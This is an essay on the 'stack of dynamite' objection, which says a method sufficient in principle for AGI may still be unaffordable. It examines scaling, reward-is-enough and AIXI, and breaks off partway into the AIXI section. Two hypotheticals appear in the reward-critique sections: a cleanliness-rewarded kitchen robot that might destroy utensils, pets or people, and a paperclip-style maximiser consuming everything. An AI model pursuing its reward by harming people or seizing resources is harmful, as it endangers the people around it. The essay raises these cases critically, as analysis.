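# The "stack of dynamite" objection to claims that a method suffices for AGI in principle

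## What the objection says

Some researchers hold that a method already in use is enough, in principle, to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The "stack of dynamite" objection is that enough dynamite would also, in principle, lift something to the Moon, but the stack would have to be larger than anyone could pay for. Showing that a method would work, given enough of it, therefore does not yet show that the method will get us to AGI.

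Claims of sufficiency in principle are as old as the field. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project, the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine can simulate it. *Intelligence in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reprints the text. The proposers asked for ten men and two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one of their problems. They did see a gap between principle and practice. They wrote that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small, but that the major obstacle was that people did not know how to write programs that made full use of them. The conjecture is still unsettled, and if it is true, it is true regardless of whether AGI could have arrived in 1960 or will not arrive until 2500.

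Today the claim usually concerns reinforcement learning (RL) or the scaling of neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the program's output. An RL system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. The best-known sufficiency claim about RL is the reward-is-enough hypothesis of 2021. Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* summarises it as the conjecture that good enough RL agents are a path to AGI.

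Scaling means improving a system by using more parameters, training data and compute. Compute is the amount of calculation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The main example of scaling is the large language models behind today's chatbots. Developers first train such a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then train it further, often with RL. The compute that the finished model uses to answer a question is called inference compute. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's error or score to its compute, data or size.

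The goal is harder to define than the methods. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes AGI as AI that can match or exceed people across virtually any intellectual task, but also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, considers AGI already achieved. His definition requires an agent that creates a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, which leaves little to argue about. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) doubts that intelligence comes in amounts at all, and notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected seventy-odd definitions from experts. If he is right, picturing minds at different heights above the ground misleads both sides. But the objection doesn't need that picture. It needs a criterion that a system either meets or fails, and an estimate of the resources needed to meet it.

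### The argument and three readings of it

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Method M would produce AGI, given enough of some resource R.
2. The amount of R that M needs is more than anyone can pay for by date T.
3. Therefore premise 1 gives no reason to expect AGI from M by date T.

R may be compute, data, time or some mixture of them. The objector accepts premise 1, at least for the sake of argument, so everything turns on premise 2. For dynamite we accept it at once, because we know enough physics to work out the amount. For AGI nobody can do the corresponding sum, and the image does nothing to supply it. An objector who has no figure for the cost can still fall back on a weaker premise:

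2′. Premise 1 leaves open how much of R the method needs.

This is plainly true, and it supports the weaker conclusion that we can't infer anything about T from premise 1 alone. That conclusion doesn't depend on a forecast.

The objection does not require anyone to think that AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends impossibility, but it also sets out the opposing argument that brains are physical systems and physical systems are computable, so a computer can in principle do anything that a brain does. Some of the support for that argument comes from the universal approximation theorems, which show, roughly, that a large enough neural network can imitate any well-behaved function as closely as one likes. Someone who raises the dynamite objection can accept every step of this. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) likens the optimism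 drawn from such theorems to the remark that some possible English sentence describes quantum gravity perfectly. The difficulty lies in finding that sentence, and the paper calls the remark "Interesting and true (probably), but useless."

A method is sufficient in principle if it would produce AGI given some amount of computing, data and time, however large. It is feasible in practice if, by a stated date, someone could pay for the amount it needs. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes a similar distinction by calling an AGI agent "realizable" if a physical system with limited computing power and storage can run it. Theoretical designs for AGI existed by then, but most were either incomputable, meaning that no program could carry them out exactly, or intractable. An intractable problem is one that a computer could solve in theory, but the time or memory required grows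 too fast with the size of the problem for any real machine.

People use the dynamite image to make different claims. Some mean only that the sufficiency claim gives no information about when AGI will arrive. Others predict that the method will fail in practice because nobody will ever be able to afford enough of it. A third claim is that whatever finally succeeds will owe its success to ingredients that the sufficiency claim left out, much as a Moon rocket depends on pumps, nozzles and guidance as well as on fuel that burns.

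The point about dates can hold even if the prediction of failure and the claim about missing ingredients are both false. Suppose that in 2035 a company trains a much larger version of a present-day model, adds no new idea, and gets AGI. The method worked and nothing was missing. But "this method is enough in principle" would have been just as true if the same success had come in 2135, so nobody could have used that statement alone to tell which date was right.

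Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance that no amount of resources would let the method produce AGI, a 10 per cent chance that it will produce AGI by 2040, and a 40 per cent chance that it could do so only later or with more resources than anyone will ever commit. A proof that the method suffices in principle rules out the first possibility and doubles the other two chances, to 20 and 80 per cent. The proof raises this person's estimate for 2040, but only because they had doubted that the method could work at all. The odds of the second possibility against the third stay at one to four, so someone who never doubted the method would learn nothing about dates from the proof.

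Predicting that a method will fail requires a different kind of evidence, about costs and results. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and describes the contrary view as a hunch that such a crude strategy could not create superintelligence. Some eminent researchers share this hunch, including Yann LeCun, who said before he left Meta that scaling language models will not by itself lead to human-level AI. If the imagined company of 2035 succeeded, LeCun would be wrong, but someone who had made claims only about dates would have nothing to retract.

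The claim about missing ingredients has some support from people who build these systems. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who works on RL, discusses it in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He thinks Q-learning, an RL algorithm whose core fits into about a line of code, is a good idea, but says such algorithms need "an awful lot of extra stuff supporting" them. His example is a network that Gerald Tesauro trained with RL in the 1990s to play backgammon, which it did remarkably well. For years afterwards, Littman's students tried the same approach on other problems and mostly failed. Littman came to believe that the result depended on Tesauro's skill as well as the technology. He also says that the networks of the time were unreliable, so better networks might have made that skill unnecessary.

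Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a related point about language models. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says the field has now returned to research "just with big computers". *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* takes the opposite view. Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people look very efficient when they learn to drive in about thirty hours. The essay argues that those hours follow roughly two decades of pretraining, and that whatever AGI still lacks will probably resemble existing algorithms. It considers a much larger version of an existing RL system plausible for driving, though this would require more than a thousand times the memory of the computers in current Teslas. On this view, AGI may need much more hardware but no important new ingredient.

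The claim about ingredients risks being true by definition. No system has run on a bare method, so after any success someone can point to engineering that the original claim did not mention. The claim about ingredients has content only if its defender states beforehand which additions would count.

### When the cost meets the budget

Both the price of a method and the money available for it change over time. Let C(t) be the lowest cost at which anyone could reach AGI by the method at date t, and let B(t) be the largest sum that any company or government would commit to it. The method becomes feasible at the first date when

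C(t) ≤ B(t).

Falling costs can close the gap, and so can growing budgets. Sufficiency in principle fixes neither quantity.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is now a million times B. A million is about twenty doublings. If the cost halves every h years and the budget doubles every g years, the gap closes after

log₂(C/B) / (1/h + 1/g) years.

With h and g both equal to two, the budget closes a million-fold gap in about 20 years, or 40 if it stops growing. For a trillion-fold gap, both figures double. If the budget stops growing and the cost stops falling, the budget never reaches the cost. A cost that looks absurd today may come within reach in one working life, so an objector who points to the size of the stack also has to explain why the trends will stop.

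History has examples of both a better method lowering the cost and a larger budget meeting it. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* recalls Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', and whose aeroplane fell into the Potomac in 1903. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and learned from bicycles that constant correction can keep an unstable machine upright. Their better method brought the cost of flight down to what two bicycle mechanics could pay. For the atomic bomb, the budget rose instead. The article cites the historian Alex Wellerstein, who calculated that Los Alamos, where the physicists worked, accounted for 4 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion, while 80 per cent went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium. An objector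 in 1940 who called the bomb possible in principle but ruinously expensive would have been right about the expense, but wrong to conclude that it would not be built.

The two quantities are not independent. Littman says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that the difficulty of AI problems grows explosively as one considers more possibilities, but that computers have also improved exponentially under Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, so researchers could simply wait. He thinks this has to end because the cost of developing each new generation of chips also doubles, and at some point the money runs out. If he is right, part of the fall in C happens only while B keeps rising. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is also wary of extrapolation, and says in R&D World that scaling laws are empirical observations and not a property of the universe.

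Some resources are hard to buy at any price. Experiments on living systems take years to produce results, as News India Times notes about cancer research, and a larger budget does not make cells grow faster. If a learner needs experience from such experiments, C(t) has to include the time spent waiting for results.

### The literal case

Rocketry shows what a better method does to the cost. A rocket moves by throwing mass backwards, and it has to carry the mass that it will throw later. If the rocket has mass m and expels a small amount of propellant at exhaust velocity v, conservation of momentum gives a gain in speed of v times the fraction of the mass expelled. Adding up these gains over the whole burn gives the rocket equation:

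mass at start / mass at end = exp(Δv / v),

where Δv ("delta-v") is the total change of speed that the trip demands. Reaching orbit around the Earth takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. With an illustrative exhaust velocity of 2 km/s, the ratio is exp(4.7), or about 110: each tonne that arrives needs 109 tonnes of propellant at the start, and the arriving tonne includes the tanks and engines, so almost nothing remains for cargo. At 4.4 km/s, roughly what a good hydrogen engine achieves, the ratio is about 8.5.

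The exhaust velocity rose by a factor of 2.2, and the mass ratio fell by a factor of 13. Going on from orbit towards the Moon takes about another 3.1 km/s, which raises the mass ratios to about 520 and 17 and increases the better engine's advantage to a factor of 30. A better method changes the exponent, so its benefit grows with the difficulty of the trip.

The rocket equation also gives a finite mass ratio for any exhaust velocity above zero, so every propellant is sufficient in principle, even a jet of water at 50 metres per second. With that jet, the mass ratio needed to reach orbit would have 82 digits, and the observable universe does not contain enough matter to launch a gram.

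A dozen kilograms of dynamite hold enough energy to lift a kilogram to the Moon, since the lift takes about 60 megajoules and dynamite releases roughly 5 megajoules per kilogram. But an explosion sends its energy in all directions at once and wrecks the cargo. Project Orion, an American study of spacecraft that would ride on a series of explosions, made progress on this problem. In 1959 its team flew small models on chemical charges. For space travel, they planned to use nuclear bombs, which hold far more energy per kilogram. If such a ship had reached the Moon, people could have argued for a long time over whether explosives had proved sufficient or whether the credit belonged to the bombs, the plate that caught the blast and the shock absorbers behind it.

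AGI has no counterpart to the rocket equation. Nobody knows whether a given improvement in learning methods reduces the resources needed by a constant factor or changes the exponent at which they grow. The dynamite comparison is persuasive in large part because we have this kind of knowledge about rockets.

### Relatives of the image

The phrase "stack of dynamite" has no known published source. Similar images are common, but most of them imply a stronger claim. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI research from the 1960s on, compared its early successes to climbing a tree to reach the Moon. Mind Matters' *We Can’t Build a Hut to the Moon* (2023) describes a tribe that notices a hut's roof brings them closer to the Moon and puts all its resources into a gigantic hut. Trees and huts are the wrong kind of thing for reaching the Moon, whatever one spends, so these images suit people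 who think that the method will fail or that an ingredient is missing. The dynamite objection concedes that the method would work and disputes the amount needed.

The most careful version comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. His *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares AI research since 1956 to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects deep learning to have enormous effects, as aeroplanes did. But in his analogy, human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and a century of improvements to winged aircraft would not get anyone there, because that takes rockets, which work on different principles. Brooks says he held this belief before he found the analogy, which is a reason to treat the analogy as an illustration of his view rather than evidence for it.

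Brooks's best point is about the size of the problem. Surface gravity grows in proportion to diameter for a planet of fixed density, and Brooks says chemical rockets probably could not put people into orbit from an Earth twice as wide. The rocket equation supports him. Orbital speed would roughly double, which would square the mass ratio, raising it from 8.5 to 72. On an Earth four times as wide, the other case he mentions, the ratio would exceed 5,000. Nobody two hundred years ago could have said whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, and Brooks thinks we are as ignorant about the depth of the "gravity well" around human-level intelligence. This argument implies that we don't know C(t), which is hard to reconcile with his confidence that the goal will stay out of reach for a long, long time, since C(t) may also turn out to be low.

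A reader commented on the essay that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, while the space between present AI and human-level AI is full of useful things. A half-built Moon rocket earns nothing, but a system well short of AGI can still be sold, and the revenue can fund a larger one. The reader also acknowledged that useful intermediate systems can encourage people to keep extending a method that may not reach AGI.

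In a 2021 online discussion of AI risk, one commenter compared current learning algorithms to a tube of compressed gunpowder. He argued that the tube will never reach space, however much gunpowder it holds, because spaceflight needs a more complex system of fuel and oxygen, but he admitted that he could not prove the parallel. Someone replied that a large enough neural network, unlike gunpowder, might help to invent a better version of its own kind. If so, the method would reduce its own cost, and C(t) would fall faster the more anyone spent on the method.

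Alexander raises a similar possibility for RL. People can design RL agents, so an AGI should be able to as well, and he asks whether any environment's rewards would lead an RL agent to design others. Some of the work has already begun to shift to machines. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code its engineers merge, according to News India Times. The figure is self-reported and does not measure how much cheaper AGI has become.

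## The claim that reward is enough, and the replies to it

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published *Reward is enough* in 2021. The paper hypothesizes that intelligence, in both animals and machines, serves the single purpose of obtaining reward. It also conjectures that a powerful RL agent could become an AGI. Most of the replies below attack the hypothesis, while the dynamite objection concerns the conjecture.

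### From one reward to many abilities

In the paper's version of RL, the agent chooses each action based on everything it has observed and done so far, and tries to maximize some total of its rewards, such as their sum over a fixed period or their average per step. The environment includes everything except the decision-maker, even the agent's own body. It keeps changing while the agent thinks, so an agent facing a lion can't deliberate for long about whether to run.

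Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in ...". To stay fed, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to hide them, remember the places and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. It doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill, because avoiding hunger requires all three. The reward can be quite arbitrary. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects, and suggest that to do this really well it may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a company.

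The hypothesis that reward is enough is stronger than the claim that a suitable reward can produce any chosen behaviour. A designer who rewards grammatical sentences may well get them, but the designer chose that ability in advance. According to the hypothesis, abilities appear without anyone choosing them, and many different rewards produce much the same ones, because the complexity of the world makes them necessary.

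For an agent that maximises its reward, the inference is nearly a tautology. If collecting the most pebbles possible requires a company, then an agent that collects the most possible has a company. But real agents fall short of the maximum, and "Reward is enough" does not say how close an agent must come before it needs the harder abilities. Suppose an agent can collect a thousand pebbles a day by walking along the nearest beach, or a million by running a quarry. If it improves by small adjustments, it may stay on the beach for ever, because a half-built quarry produces no pebbles and the reward for quarrying can't reinforce anything until the agent has quarried.

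"Reward is Enough" treats general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts, in the same way as the squirrel's memory. The paper argues that an artificial agent with a rich enough stream of experience might have to master many different subgoals just to keep its battery charged, so maximising that one reward should be enough to produce an AGI.

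Silver and colleagues acknowledge that how to build such an agent is a separate question. They define a good agent as one that succeeds in obtaining reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". They propose that it should learn from experience, because no designer could prepare it for everything it would encounter over a long life in a complex world. They conjecture that powerful RL agents in complex environments "will in practice give rise to sophisticated expressions of intelligence", which would offer a complete pathway to AGI.

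The words "in practice" make this claim bolder than one of sufficiency in principle. Yet just before them, "Reward is enough" declines to offer "any theoretical guarantee on the sample efficiency" of such agents. It says that how fast and how far abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its inductive biases (the assumptions a learner has before it sees any data), and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. Later the paper asks whether sample-efficient agents for complex, unknown environments must exist at all. It lists things that might help, such as learning to predict future reward, building a model of the surroundings and watching other agents, then accepts the challenge "head-on" and invites others to join. It does not specify an amount of compute, experience or money, or a date, so a "sufficiently powerful" agent is just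 one that has enough of whatever the task takes.

"Reward is Enough" cites as evidence systems that did well in settings it describes as far narrower than the environments animals face. The best known is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned openings, how to judge territory and how to keep its king safe, though no one had specified these as goals.

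"Reward Is Enough" applies a stricter standard to a rival method, learning from a fixed store of recorded behaviour. It argues that a system could not become intelligent this way, however large the store, because the data that would solve a new problem will often have a "negligible probability" of being in it. For example, a record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. Here the paper itself makes the dynamite objection, since a large enough record of random behaviour would contain the nut harvester somewhere, but nobody could collect it. An agent that acts for itself has a real advantage because it can direct its search, but the size of that advantage depends on sample efficiency, which the paper doesn't guarantee.

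### Goals that one number may not capture

Some critics doubt that reward can express everything we would want an intelligent system to do. They usually target Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) connect this hypothesis to AI through a definition from John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. They reason that if this definition is right and every goal is a matter of reward, then anyone who solves RL has solved AI.

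Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found goals for which this fails. Singh and Precup are among the authors. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's present situation and action, and ignores what it did earlier. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. We want it to press different colours in the two rooms, and we don't mind which comes first. Let f be the reward for each colour in the first room and g the reward in the second. Both acceptable plans should earn the best possible total, M:

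f(red) + g(blue) = M and f(blue) + g(red) = M.

Adding these equations and regrouping gives

[f(red) + g(red)] + [f(blue) + g(blue)] = 2M.

Neither bracket can exceed M, because M is the best total, so both equal M. Whatever f and g we choose, the two plans we wanted to rule out, red twice and blue twice, earn exactly as much as the ones we wanted.

Such cases are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated environments, most of them with four states and three actions, and drew random sets of acceptable policies, where a policy is a rule that fixes the action in each state. In nearly every setting, some of these sets had no Markov reward that made all the acceptable policies best and the rest worse. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Such problems are often easy to fix, though. If the agent in the second room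 can see which button it pressed in the first, the reward can depend on both presses, which solves the problem.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a self-driving car has to balance speed against several kinds of harm. Silver's group had already argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But weighted sums can never select certain compromises. Suppose three ways of running a delivery van score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on speed and safety. With weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always scores 0.4, while one of the extremes scores at least 0.5. A reward equal to the lower of the two scores does select the compromise, so this example counts only against weighted sums. A better example, which Vamplew and colleagues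 also mention, is a lexicographic ordering, in which safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. If both quantities vary continuously, no single number can represent that ordering.

Bowling and colleagues set out exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them, and prove that a Markov reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences obey five axioms. Four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. One must be able to compare any two prospects, and the comparisons must not run in a circle. Mixing each of two prospects with the same third one must not reverse the preference between them. And for any prospect that lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on the better and the worse must be exactly as good.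 The fifth axiom is new and concerns time. If the same experience comes before either of two futures A and B, the difference in their value u may shrink, but only by a factor γ that depends on that experience:

u(experience, then A) − u(experience, then B) = γ × [u(A) − u(B)], with γ between 0 and 1.

Ordinary goals can break these rules. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as it can while keeping its average safety score at or above zero. Plan A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, and plan B earns 3 with a score of −1, so the company must choose A. Now suppose it mixes each plan with a very cautious plan C, which earns 0 and scores +1, by tossing a coin to decide which of the two to follow. A mixed with C earns 0.5 on average. B mixed with C earns 1.5 with an average safety score of 0, which meets the safety requirement, so the company now prefers the mixture with B. This reversal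 violates the third axiom. It could mean that reward fails to capture a sensible goal or that the goal was less sensible than it looked, and the theorem doesn't settle which.

Unlimited compute would not change these results, because more compute helps an agent pursue a reward but does not affect which preferences a reward can represent. However, the results are only limited evidence against the claim about AGI. In a footnote, Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older reward hypothesis. Theirs requires only that some reward bring out general intelligence, not that every goal have a reward. A system could do most intellectual work as well as people can even if no Markov reward could represent the goal of pressing two different buttons.

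Vamplew's group also argues that if the unlimited pursuit of one reward does produce general intelligence, it is a dangerous way to get it. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that consumes everything within reach to make more paperclips. Free compute would increase the danger. Anyone who raises this objection has to take the sufficiency claim seriously.

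### Is the claim circular?

Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, calls the hypothesis so vague it is almost meaningless. *Reward is enough* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares this to Molière's scholar, who explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

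Sutton has come close to agreeing. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen José Hanson, he says that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". If so, it is unsurprising that reward maximisers are intelligent.

The charge of circularity applies to the link between intelligence and reward in the 2021 paper. But the paper also makes an empirical claim, which could be false, that a learner with one reward in one rich world would acquire language, planning and social skill together. Perhaps each ability needs its own training target, as many researchers used to assume.

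Roitblat also argues that reward can only select among behaviours that already exist. He points out that a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. He says past claims for general learning mechanisms failed because the hard part of the problem was solved outside the mechanism. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that learned the past tense of English verbs, apparently from examples alone. Two critics then showed that its representation of sounds already contained the information it needed. Roitblat finds the same pattern in AlphaZero. Its designers gave it the rules, a board it could read, a fixed menu of legal moves, itself as an opponent and a method for searching ahead. According to TechTalks, there is no evidence that it could learn even Monopoly.

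The objection that reward cannot create the alternatives is partly about compute. Reward cannot teach a mouse to fly, because a mouse has no wings, but a program that writes text can already produce any text, including every proof and every design. With 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10^1477 texts of a thousand characters, so a learner that tries them at random would reach a good one only with unlimited compute. For such a program, the objection becomes the dynamite objection, that reward takes too long to find the alternatives.

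Roitblat also complains that reward gets credit for what the designers supply. Silver and colleagues allow designers to give an artificial agent knowledge in advance, as evolution gives a newborn gazelle what it needs to run from lions before it has learned anything about them. But they set no limit on how much the designers may supply. If engineers provide the representations, the search method and the list of possible actions, reward may be enough for what remains, but we learn little about reward from that.

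### Experience has a price

The objection that the method would work but need too many resources is rarer in print than one might expect, and is usually mixed with others. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, discusses a kitchen robot that Silver's group describes, which is rewarded only for cleanliness. The group expects it to learn to recognise utensils, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to be tidier. Glukhov points out that it could also keep the kitchen clean by destroying the utensils, the pets and the family. He concludes that people have to impose prohibitions on the robot from outside.

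Glukhov grants that the reward could include those prohibitions, so the robot's violence doesn't refute the hypothesis. His better argument is about how the robot would learn. He accepts that it might learn by trial and error what a spotless glass is, but only after numerous attempts and with a human evaluator always present. He sees no practical way for it to learn not to break glasses, or not to kill. The trials would use up glasses and evaluators' time, and in the worst case would kill people. Suppose that one household skill takes 100,000 attempts, and that a person needs a minute to judge each. The judging alone would take about 1,670 hours, most of a working year, and a faster computer wouldn't shorten it.

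Glukhov argues that people face the same shortage of trials. To learn from reward alone whether starting a company pays, a person would have to start many companies and separate skill from luck in the results. Nobody lives long enough to do that, so people rely on customs, norms and rules of thumb. He takes this as evidence that reward doesn't explain behaviour. It is also consistent with the weaker claim that reward could teach these lessons if a lifetime allowed enough trials.

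Vamplew and colleagues identify another difficulty, which is designing the reward. They accept, for the sake of argument, that intelligent behaviour can arise from a single reward, but reply that this doesn't make the reward feasible to construct. We may describe a squirrel as maximising "survival", but an engineer can't tell from that description what number to send to a machine at each moment. Vamplew's group also concedes that an agent with one reward might develop several internal objectives by itself, and says only that building them in is more practical. On these points, they disagree with Silver's group about practicality.

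If R in the argument stands for computing alone, free computing defeats the practical objection. But most of the objection can still stand if R also includes broken glasses, hours of supervision and the thought that goes into a good reward.

### A problem or a technique

When Hanson asked why the 2021 paper contained nothing on how an agent builds a model of the world, Sutton told AIhub that it couldn't, because the paper was about the problem: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." The term "RL" is ambiguous here because it can refer to a problem, the methods for solving it, or the field that studies them. Silver and colleagues compare it to "mountain climbing", which can mean the task of getting up a peak, the ropes and pitons, or the pastime.

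If RL is defined as the task of obtaining reward, any system that obtains plenty of reward has performed it, however the system works. One such system would try every policy and keep the best. With four states and three actions there are only 3⁴ = 81 policies, so the search is quick. With 100 states and 10 actions there are 10^100, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This system is sufficient in principle for any finite problem that it can replay as often as needed, but it is useless for almost all of them. The broad definition also makes RL hard to avoid. Bowling and colleagues remark that a system able to achieve everything we mean by goals would have to maximise reward at least implicitly, so RL may be necessary for AI as well as sufficient. But if any successful machine would confirm that RL is enough, the claim can't help us predict which machine will succeed, or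 when.

A narrow definition of RL, by contrast, makes the claim that RL will produce AGI very risky, and an experiment could show it to be false. For example, RL could mean Q-learning, the algorithm that Littman praised for its brevity, with a stated network and budget, no human data, and a reward only at the end of each task.

A third definition, between these two, is closer to ordinary usage. A system does RL if its outputs can be better or worse but nobody can supply the correct output, even afterwards, so the system has to explore. AlphaZero does RL in this sense, but language model pretraining does not, because the next word of the text is the correct answer. The 2021 conjecture seems to concern this kind of RL. It is partly testable, because "Reward is enough" predicts that such agents will work across many rewards and environments "with minimal or even zero modification". But the paper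 also allows for algorithms that nobody has discovered yet, so a failed experiment doesn't refute the conjecture. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles stops improving, a defender can still expect a better agent to succeed.

The choice of definition also affects how much credit reward gets for present systems. If a pretrained language model became an AGI after further training with RL, that would count as a success for reward under the broad definition, but under the ordinary one a large share of the credit would belong to the human-written text used in pretraining.

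### What the proponents offer now

In Sutton's 2021 interview, Hanson recalls that Doug Lenat, whose Cyc project employed people to type in the world's common knowledge, predicted that it would become generally intelligent in 2001. Sutton adds that Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, used to say that intelligence would take 10,000 facts, then 100,000, then a million, and "the number just keeps getting bigger and bigger". AIhub records that both men were amused, but Minsky had at least given figures specific enough to show that his estimate was growing. Sutton gives no corresponding figure for how much experience, money or time reward would require. He defends reward as a single number, calling this a "null hypothesis" that he will keep for as long as he can, and cites AlphaZero and evolution as cases where a simple goal produced great complexity.

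Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in a 2025 essay. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that agents should learn mainly from their own interaction with the world instead of from human data. Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build such agents. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he complains that a language model's weights stop changing once people begin to use it, and says that a system that has stopped learning can't have real expertise.

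The founders' plans show how much they think is still missing. Javed calls the lack of continual learning an algorithmic gap. Updating a whole network on a single new example damages what it already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers this "totally curable". His cure gives every weight its own learning speed, so that most weights barely move, and keeps adding new units with random starting values for training to test. After that, he says, an agent must discover its own abstractions, learn a model of the world in terms of them, and plan with that model. He doubts that any system yet learns a model and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero looks like a counterexample, since it did so for board games and Atari games, and Javed narrows the claim to abstractions that a system has found for itself.

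Sutton therefore doesn't defend simply scaling up present-day RL. He tells Sequoia Capital that the field needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they improve with more computing. In terms of rocketry, he wants a higher exhaust velocity. He half agrees with the prediction that existing methods will need too many resources, so that prediction is a weak objection to his position. The 2021 conjecture, then, is about methods that Sutton, its best-known defender, is still trying to invent, and nobody can yet estimate the resources they would need.

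He and Javed also propose the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, so every agent must rely on severe approximations and keep correcting them. If they are right, no agent will ever maximise reward in a rich environment. The squirrel argument is about which abilities a perfect maximiser would have, but we need to know which ones a very imperfect maximiser would acquire, and after how much experience.

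Oak Lab wants a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Javed admits that this is impossible with current technology, because holding a trillion parameters in memory would probably use more power than that, and he looks to where hardware will be in five to ten years. Sutton hopes to have a much better form of continual learning, which is one component of the project, in "the next couple years", and says of the larger ambition, "I think it's within reach." These are the closest he comes in either interview to giving a date or the resources needed.

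Running a mind on 20 watts for a year would take about 175 kilowatt-hours, which a household can buy for a few tens of dollars, so if Oak Lab succeeded, almost anyone could afford to keep such a mind switched on. That figure excludes what it would take to give the mind the experience it needs to be worth having. Sutton partly addresses this by pointing out that digital agents are easy to copy, so each new one can start from what an earlier one has learned. Copying would spread the expense over many machines, but it would not shorten the time the first one needs to learn.

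## What mathematics says about methods with unlimited computing

Silver and colleagues gave no figure for the resources that a reward-maximising agent would need to reach AGI. Mathematicians have calculated this figure for a few theoretical designs. These designs are the clearest examples of methods that suffice in principle but are useless in practice, and the calculations also show why they need so many resources.

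### AIXI and its bounded version

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an RL agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI treats every possible computer program as a guess about how its world works and gives short programs more weight than long ones. It then picks the action that does best on average across all the guesses that fit its experience. Let a stand for an action and e for what the agent perceives in return, which includes a reward r. At step k, with plans that reach as far as step m, AIXI chooses

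aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)).

Each max or Σ ranges over the symbol in brackets after it, and "arg max" means the action with the highest value. The last sum covers every program q that would output exactly the perceptions in question when given the agent's actions, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. At the right, each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose the agent has seen 0101010101. A program that prints 01 forever takes 20 bits, and one that prints 01 five times and then only 1s takes 30. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter one has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight, so AIXI gives a much higher probability to the pattern continuing. The sums further left average over what might happen next, and each max represents the agent choosing the best action available at that step.

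No computer can carry this out. Finding the programs that fit requires knowing which programs will eventually produce output and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this.

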